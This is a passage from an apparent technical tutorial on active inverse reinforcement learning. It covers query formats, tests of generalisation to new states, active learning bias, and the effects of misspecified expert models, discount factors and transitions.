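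Other formats only require the expert to recognise good behaviour. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) show the expert two trajectories and ask which is better. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, but a person who can't control a robot arm well may still manage to compare two attempts. Brown and colleagues have the learner demonstrate its own policy from the riskiest state while the expert marks the good and bad parts. An older method that chose these demonstrations by information gain learned more from each one, but choosing took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds using value at risk.

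### A new question does not rescue an unrestricted class

If the reward can be any function of state and action, it has nm separate unknowns, one for each state-action pair. Changing the type of question changes how many of them an answer involves, but it doesn't connect them.

Suppose there are 100 states with four actions each, every policy is possible, each state has a single best action, and the expert never errs. Then there are 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ policies to tell apart.

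| Question | Possible answers | Number needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do in x? | 4 | 100 |
| Is a the best action in x? | 2 | 300 |
| Which of two trajectories is better? | 2 | at least 200 |
| What is the reward for a in x? | any number | 400 |
| Show a demonstration through ten different states | up to 4¹⁰ | at least 10, with 100 actions in total |

If the learner asks "is a the best action in x?", the expert may answer "no" three times in each state before the learner can deduce that the fourth action is best. A comparison has two possible answers, so the learner needs at least 200 comparisons to distinguish 2²⁰⁰ policies. Exact rewards contain more information than the learner needs, but it still has to ask for all 400. If rewards have no upper limit, an action whose reward it hasn't asked for could be the best in its state or the worst. Whole demonstrations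 reduce the number of requests, but the expert still has to act in all 100 states.

Only a question about the class itself avoids this, such as "do you treat all patches of mud alike?" If the map has 30 patches and the expert says yes, one unknown replaces 30, and an answer about one patch then applies to the other 29. The reduction comes from the restriction the expert supplied, so it holds only if the expert described its own preferences accurately.

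## Checking whether the result holds in new states

A learner can fail in new states because its candidates don't connect the states, which leaves it guessing wherever the expert hasn't been asked, or because they connect the states wrongly, which leads it to make confident but false predictions. The designer can check for both problems, and some of the checks take none of the expert's time.

### Before the first question

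The first check needs only a computer. The designer draws about 1,000 rewards from the prior and finds the best actions for each. The designer then calculates how often "right" is best in some state y, first among all the draws and then among those where "right" is best in another state x. If the two shares are the same, an answer of "right" in x won't help the learner in y.

Suppose the reward on the 21-state line is 1 in a single peak state and 0 elsewhere, and the peak is equally likely to be any state. "Right" is the only best action at state 5 if the peak is somewhere from 6 to 21, and the probability of that is 16/21, or about 76%. If a reliable expert goes right at state 11, the peak must be at 11 or beyond, so the probability rises to 100%. Now suppose instead that all 2,097,152 policies are equally likely. Exactly half of those that go right at 11 also go right at 5, so the probability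 of going right at 5 stays at 50%.

With 1,000 draws, a change of up to about three percentage points could be chance. The line has 210 pairs of states, so about ten would show a larger change by chance alone. The designer should retest any pair that shows a larger change, using fresh draws. Fixing the answers in a handful of states at once is also worthwhile, because some links appear only when several answers combine.

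This check can't show whether the learner's assumptions are true. The one-peak prior passes it easily even if the real expert has two peaks. The designer should add a few simulated experts who break the learner's assumptions to the trial run, to see how badly the learner does and whether the later checks would detect the failure.

### While the learner is asking

Once the real expert is answering, the designer can compare the learner with two baselines that get the same number of answers. One has the same reward class and prior but asks about states at random, without repeats. If it does just as well, the learner's choice of questions isn't helping. The other is a lookup table that returns the expert's answer where it has one and a random guess elsewhere. In states without an answer, the table scores 1/m, and anything the learner scores above that is generalisation. The random questions take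 some of the expert's time, but their answers can also serve as test data for the main learner.

Another check requires no extra questions. Before each question, the program records the probability it gives to each answer. If the answers it rates at 90% turn out right only 60% of the time, some assumption is wrong. But an active learner mostly asks about states where it is unsure, so these records contain little evidence about the states where it is sure.

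### After the last question

The final test therefore needs states that the designer picks at random and keeps out of learning, along with every recording of what the expert did there. Arora and Doshi mention withholding some of the recorded demonstrations for this purpose, but this works only if the withheld recordings contain new states. If ten recordings all follow the same route, a table built from eight of them will match the other two perfectly but contain no actions for states off that route.

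If the learner matches a reliable expert in all of 29 randomly drawn states, the designer can be 95% confident that the learner is wrong in less than 10% of states. To lower that limit to 5%, the learner must match the expert in all of 59 states. If the expert errs 10% of the time, even a perfect learner will disagree with the expert in about six of the 59. The designer should therefore ask the expert again in those states and count only the disagreements that persist.

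The share of matching actions weights all mistakes equally. Arora and Doshi point out that a mistake in a single state can ruin a task, while two different policies can be equally good. They prefer to compare how well the learned policy and the expert's policy would score under the true reward. This works only when the true reward is known, as in simulation. With a real expert, the designer can at least test more heavily in the states where the learner will spend its time, and report those results separately.

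A reward meant for use in other environments has to be tested in some of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested rewards learned from 100 demonstrations on 1,000 sets of transitions that the learner had never seen. The worst shortfall was 0.13 for a learner that chose among its training environments from the start, 0.20 for one that took them in turn, and 0.24 for one that trained in a single environment. Copying the expert's policy from one environment gave 0.20, so inferring a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer than imitation. The paper also proves that if the new environment depends on aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, part of the error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects.

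### A line with two peaks

Now suppose the expert on the line likes two states equally, 5 and 16, and always heads for the nearer one. The learner still assumes a single peak and an expert who never errs. It queries state 11, where the expert goes right because 16 is five steps away and 5 is six. The learner concludes that the peak is at 11 or beyond. It then queries 16, where the expert is indifferent and happens to go left, and 14 and 15, where the expert goes right. This narrows the peak to 15 or 16.

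| States | 1–4 | 5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16 | 17–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | right | either | left | right | either | left |
| Learner | right | right | right | right | left | left |

The learner is wrong in all five states from 6 to 10 and certain of its answer in each. It will never ask about them again, because both remaining candidates predict the same move there, so another answer appears worthless. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help much, since a learner that expects 10% errors is still more than 99% confident in each of the five states after the same four answers.

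Random checks reveal the problem quickly. Seven states drawn at random from the 17 the learner hasn't asked about have a 96% chance of including at least one of the five. If the expert never errs, a single answer of "left" in one of those five contradicts both remaining candidates, so the designer knows the class itself is wrong.

A learner that starts well ahead of the plain table and later falls behind it has probably excluded the truth. After four answers, the one-peak learner is right in 16 of the 21 states, and it never improves. A table filled in at random is right in about 13 states at that point, but it catches up after ten answers and eventually gets all 21 right.

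Allowing two peaks fixes the mistake but makes an answer about one state less informative about the others. With one peak, the answer "right" at state 11 raises the probability that "right" is the only best action at state 6 from 71% to 100%. With two equal peaks, and all 210 pairs of positions equally likely, the same answer raises it only from 55% to 57%. The learner now has a reason to ask about states 6 to 10, but it will need more answers overall.

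### When the choice of questions makes things worse

In the two-peak example, every single-peak policy is wrong in at least five states, so better questions would have exposed the error without reducing it. In other cases, the questions lead the learner to a worse candidate than it could have found. Suppose the expert goes left in state 11 and in states 19 to 21, and right in all the others. The policy "right up to 18" is wrong only at 11. But a learner that begins at 11 gets the answer "left", rules out every peak beyond it, and asks its remaining questions about the states below. It ends up going left from 11 onwards, which is wrong in seven states.

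Statisticians call this *active learning bias*. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies it for questions chosen by expected information gain. In one experiment, simulated people chose between a gamble and no change, and the learner could ask about 200 gambles. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. It learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones when this assumption was true. But when the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, chosen questions led to worse predictions than random ones, on average over 1,000 simulations. The bias was generally larger when the assumption fitted worse.

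Errors about a small share of the data can be enough to make picking the most uncertain examples worse than picking at random. This happened in the 2023 paper *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning*, where a learner picked 1,000 examples from a pool of 201,000 that included only 1,000 of a rare kind, and its model was wrong enough about the rare kind.

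The most direct remedy is to keep some randomness in the questions. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) give the learner one random case at a time and let it request the answer with a probability that depends on the answers it already has. Each answer then counts in inverse proportion to that probability. If the learner asks only one time in five about the states where it is sure, it counts each of those answers five times. They prove that the learner converges on the best candidate in its class, even if no candidate is right, provided the probability never falls below a fixed minimum. On the line with the exception at 11, the best candidate is "right up to 18".

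With a minimum probability of one in five, their simplest guarantee allows for up to 50 times as many answers as ordinary random sampling. They also give a rule that sets the probability according to how much the remaining candidates disagree, and discards candidates cautiously enough to keep the best one. With this rule, the learner never needs many more answers than random sampling would, and in their experiments it needed substantially fewer. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) similarly keeps more candidates when none is exactly right, so that the closest one is not discarded.

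Sloman and colleagues suggest testing the model class, adding exploratory questions and assuming noisier answers. On the two-peak line, after the same four answers, a learner that expects 10% errors is 99% confident at state 10, while one that expects 30% errors is about 85% confident. In their regression experiments, assuming more noise removed the bias even with the original questions, so the improvement came from drawing weaker conclusions. However, assuming more noise also makes the learner slower when its assumptions are right.

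Correcting the bias isn't always worthwhile. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that the bias hurts models with few parameters, such as linear regression, but can help large neural networks generalise. It will therefore probably hurt a reward learned from a few features. For a large reward network, it is better to train once on chosen answers and once on random ones, and compare the two on the withheld states. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) find that, apart from being unrepresentative, the questions can also amplify or dampen the error from a wrong model, and they propose a way of choosing questions that accounts for this.

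### Wrong assumptions about the expert

Even when the class contains the true reward, the learner can go wrong if its model of how the expert turns rewards into actions is inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data and any reward is possible. They count an error as harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

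| What the learner assumes | Finds the right optimal policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| The expert always acts optimally | the assumption is exactly right | no guarantee, even if the assumption is right |
| Action probabilities are proportional to exp(ηQ) | the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | the assumption is right except for η |
| The expert gets a bonus for randomness | no simple condition | the assumption is right except for the size of the bonus |

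The exponential model is therefore the safest of the three. Suppose an expert takes the best action 70% of the time and each of three others 10% of the time, no matter how much worse the others are. A learner that assumes the exponential model with η = 1 will still identify the best action in every state. But it will infer that the best action is better by the same amount in every state, so it will misjudge which mistakes lose the most reward.

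This tolerance partly depends on a rich reward class, because the learner needs a candidate reward that reproduces whatever behaviour it observes. On the terrain map, suppose the expert picks the better of two terrains 90% of the time. The odds are then 9 to 1 for road over grass, for grass over mud and for road over mud. Under the exponential model with one weight per terrain, the first two odds imply 81 to 1 for road over mud. No weights fit all three, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A restricted class lets the learner generalise but makes it more dependent on a correct model of the expert.

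Mistakes about the discount factor or the transitions are more dangerous. The earlier trivial reward for cell C, with −9 for stepping in and 1 for each bump inside, is neutral only at γ = 0.9. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish the expert's reward from the same reward plus 1,000 times this trivial one. If γ is really 0.91, stepping into C gives −9,000, but bumping there forever is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.91) ≈ 11,111, so the net value of going in is −9,000 + 0.91 × 11,111 ≈ 1,111. Anyone who plans with this reward at γ = 0.91 will head for C, regardless of what the expert wanted.

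In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) turned this into a general result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite rewards). If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no learner based on the usual models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of the assumed transitions when the reward may depend on the next state. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful, because experts with opposite rewards can have almost the same policy. For example, with η = 1, an expert who gains 0.02 from the first of two actions takes it 50.5% of the time, and one who loses 0.02 takes it 49.5% of the time.

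These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a learner whose prior favours small rewards wouldn't add a huge trivial one without a reason. Planning on the original grid with the same wrong γ still reproduces the expert's policy, so the damage appears only when the learner uses the reward in some other way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that restricting the class of rewards hardly changes which wrong models of the expert are harmless, but can make the learner robust to some errors in the discount factor or transitions. On the one-peak line, for example, γ doesn't affect the best moves. On the terrain map, if γ = 0.8, an expert who crosses two cells of grass to avoid one of mud shows that the weight of grass is above 0.44. A learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 makes only a small error, concluding that the weight is above 0.47.

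*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reaches a milder conclusion, that if the expert deviates from the assumed model, the bounds on the learner's shortfall grow only in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is. This is consistent with the 2024 result because the bounds assume a linear reward of limited size and concern the learner's return, not how close its inferred reward is to the true one. A designer who only needs good behaviour can therefore tolerate more deviation from the model than one who wants to know the expert's motives.

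Recent work also drops particular assumptions about the expert:

- *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between reward and behaviour from data instead of assuming it. This requires demonstrations from people who behave in the same way as the expert.
- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an expert who is still learning, whereas earlier work on imperfect experts assumed a fixed policy. A designer can look for such changes by repeating some early questions at the end.
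- *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who neglect some features in their first demonstrations. It asks for more demonstrations that focus on those features, and treats the first ones as less reliable about them instead of pooling everything.

Economists use these models to predict what people would do under a new policy. The danger is often a wrong reward formula, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns can bias the estimated reward and invalidate those predictions. The paper recommends flexible models for the reward and the behaviour, but making them too flexible brings back the unrestricted class, in which every policy is a possible answer.

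### From symptom to remedy

When a test fails, the designer should first ask the expert again in the same states, in case the expert made a mistake. The learner's confidence in those states then helps narrow down the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers never change predictions in other states, and accuracy there stays near 1/m | The class and prior leave the states unconnected | Strengthen the prior, or restrict the reward to a few features |
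| Predictions are good in most states but unsure in one region | Too few answers from that region | Collect more states there |
| The learner is confident and wrong in a block of states, and more answers don't help | The class excludes the true reward | Widen the class |
| The expert repeatedly acts differently in states that have the same features | A feature is missing | Add the feature |
| The same learner does better with random questions | Its own questions are unrepresentative | Collect more states at random, and check the class |
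| The policy works where the expert taught it but fails in a new environment | Many rewards fit the original data, or the discount factor or transitions are wrong | Collect demonstrations in other environments, and check both assumptions |
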